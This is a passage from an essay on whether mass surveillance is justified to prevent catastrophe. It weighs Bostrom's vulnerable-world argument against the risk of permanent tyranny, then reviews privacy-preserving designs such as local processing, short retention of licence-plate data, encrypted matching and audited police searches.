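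Nobody can know whether the urn contains a black ball, but the first premise is only that it may, and it would be rash to assume that every future weapon will be as difficult to make as a nuclear one. The second premise is hard to dispute, because if one person in ten million wanted to cause mass destruction, there would be about 800 such people worldwide.

The third and fourth premises are weaker. A dangerous technology usually needs particular materials, machines or instructions, and governments could monitor those instead of everybody's conversations. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous virus. Bostrom discusses such measures and thinks they may fail against some black balls. But surveillance may fail too. If it stopped 99% of those 800 people, eight would succeed. It would have to be nearly perfect at judging intentions,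 which is much harder than matching faces.

The fifth premise leaves out a danger that surveillance creates. A government that can detect every conspiracy can also detect all organized opposition, so a tyrant who took control of the surveillance system might be impossible to remove. Earlier tyrannies ended through revolt, defeat or disloyalty, but a worldwide one with total surveillance might face none of these. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a lasting global tyranny would itself be a catastrophe on the scale of those the system is meant to prevent.

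The comparison can be put as an inequality. Leaving aside the ordinary harms to privacy, surveillance is worth it only if

p × r > q × d

Here p is the chance of devastation without surveillance, r is the share of that chance that surveillance removes, q is the chance that surveillance leads to permanent tyranny, and d is how bad that tyranny would be compared with devastation. If p is 5%, r is 60%, q is 10% and d is one half, then p × r is 3% and q × d is 5%, so surveillance makes things worse. If p is 20% instead and the other values stay the same, p × r is 12% and surveillance is justified. All these values are guesses, and nobody has a way to measure p or q.

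Bostrom accepts that surveillance on this scale could make tyranny more likely, and he does not claim to have shown that the world is vulnerable. He suggests that societies might develop the ability to introduce such surveillance quickly but use it only if a black ball appears. He also notes that the wrong person could switch on a system kept ready in this way.

Alexy's formula gives a different answer from Bostrom's reasoning. The end of civilisation can score no more than 4, the value for a serious loss, and evidence that is merely not evidently false scores ¼. If the intrusion on privacy is serious and certain, the result is 4, so privacy easily outweighs the feared catastrophe. The formula has no score for losses vastly worse than serious ones. Multiplying probabilities by outcomes has the opposite fault, because a large enough imagined disaster can justify anything. Dworkin's position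 seems the most reasonable. He accepts that a catastrophe can override a right, but only if the government has good evidence that the danger is real and that nothing narrower would avert it. No such evidence exists today to justify watching everyone.

### Designs that reduce the conflict

More safety does not always require less privacy, although much of the argument so far is based on the assumption that it does. Engineers and lawmakers can sometimes keep most of a system's benefit while removing some of the danger.

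With *local processing*, a device analyses data itself and sends only the result. A street camera could count a crowd and transmit "412 people" without sending the video. This protects people from leaks, and from officials who later think of new uses for the recordings. Google says it can no longer answer geofence warrants now that phones store Location History themselves, which is the best evidence that local processing works. But whoever controls the software can change what it looks for. In 2021 Apple announced a plan for iPhones to check photographs for known images of child abuse before uploading them to its cloud service. Security researchers objected that governments could demand searches for other material, and Apple dropped the plan the following year.

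*Short retention* limits how far back anyone can look. New Hampshire requires police to delete number plate records within three minutes unless the plate is on a list of wanted vehicles. If cameras record a million plates a day, a three-minute limit leaves about 2,000 on file, compared with 30 million under a 30-day limit. Officers can still catch a stolen car as it passes. Under that limit, they could not have looked up a month of Melisa Kyle's travels, and a police chief could not reconstruct where his former girlfriend had been. But detectives also lose the record of which cars left the scene of a murder reported the next day. Deletion also does not stop officers from putting an innocent person's plate on the list and tracking her in real time.

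*Encrypted computation* lets organisations calculate with data they cannot read. In 2010 the FBI tried to identify bank robbers by obtaining records of more than 150,000 phones that had been near the banks and looking for the few that had been near several. Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum later designed a method for such cases. The phone companies and the agencies encrypt the lists in a way that still allows a comparison, and only the numbers that appear on several lists are decrypted. Investigators would get their lead, and nearly all of the 150,000 people would stay unknown to them.

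This protects only the people who do not match. Encryption may also make abuse harder to detect if outsiders cannot read the list of people the police are looking for. Differential privacy hides each person's contribution to a set of statistics, so it does not help when the police want to find a particular person.

*Audited queries* leave the data readable but record who searched for what, and why. The evidence on them is the most detailed and the most mixed. Flock sells a tool that flags suspicious searches for supervisors, and one police department in Georgia fired five officers this year after using it. But Mourtgos and Adams, who are former police officers, list many failures. In one Missouri city, officers gave a one-word reason for 85% of searches and linked fewer than 3% to a criminal case. In Milwaukee, a detective was assigned to investigate a colleague's misuse of plate records.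 Prosecutors later charged him with running 20 improper searches of his own, which he had logged as "test" or "training". California's state auditor examined four agencies in 2020 and found that none had ever audited any user's searches.

Logs seem to work when someone outside the police force reads them. A 2025 audit by the Illinois secretary of state found that immigration officers had received Flock data in breach of state law. City Journal notes that the FBI has audited access to its own databases for decades and can cut off agencies that break the rules, and Mourtgos and Adams want a similar system for plate readers. They also point out that the safeguards support each other, because an auditor has less to check when police keep less data and fewer officers can search it.

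Rules that limit the purposes of face searches can raise the benefit of each search as well as reduce the harm. After Detroit tightened its policy, eight of its nine face searches in 2025 concerned murders, aggravated assaults or robberies, according to Biometric Update. Such rules also address harms that technical safeguards do not. The Moscow police could have used local processing, quick deletion, encrypted matching and a perfect log when they searched for Glukhin, a peaceful protester, and still have arrested him.

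The city could combine these measures. Its cameras would count crowds without sending video, and it would delete recordings after two days instead of 30. To search for a face, officers would have to name a serious crime and get a judge's approval. An outside auditor would read the logs. A judge who had called the original plan a serious intrusion might call this one moderate. If so, and with the benefit still only plausible, Alexy's formula would give a tie instead of a clear win for privacy. To do better than a tie, the city would need a proper test of whether the cameras reduce violence.
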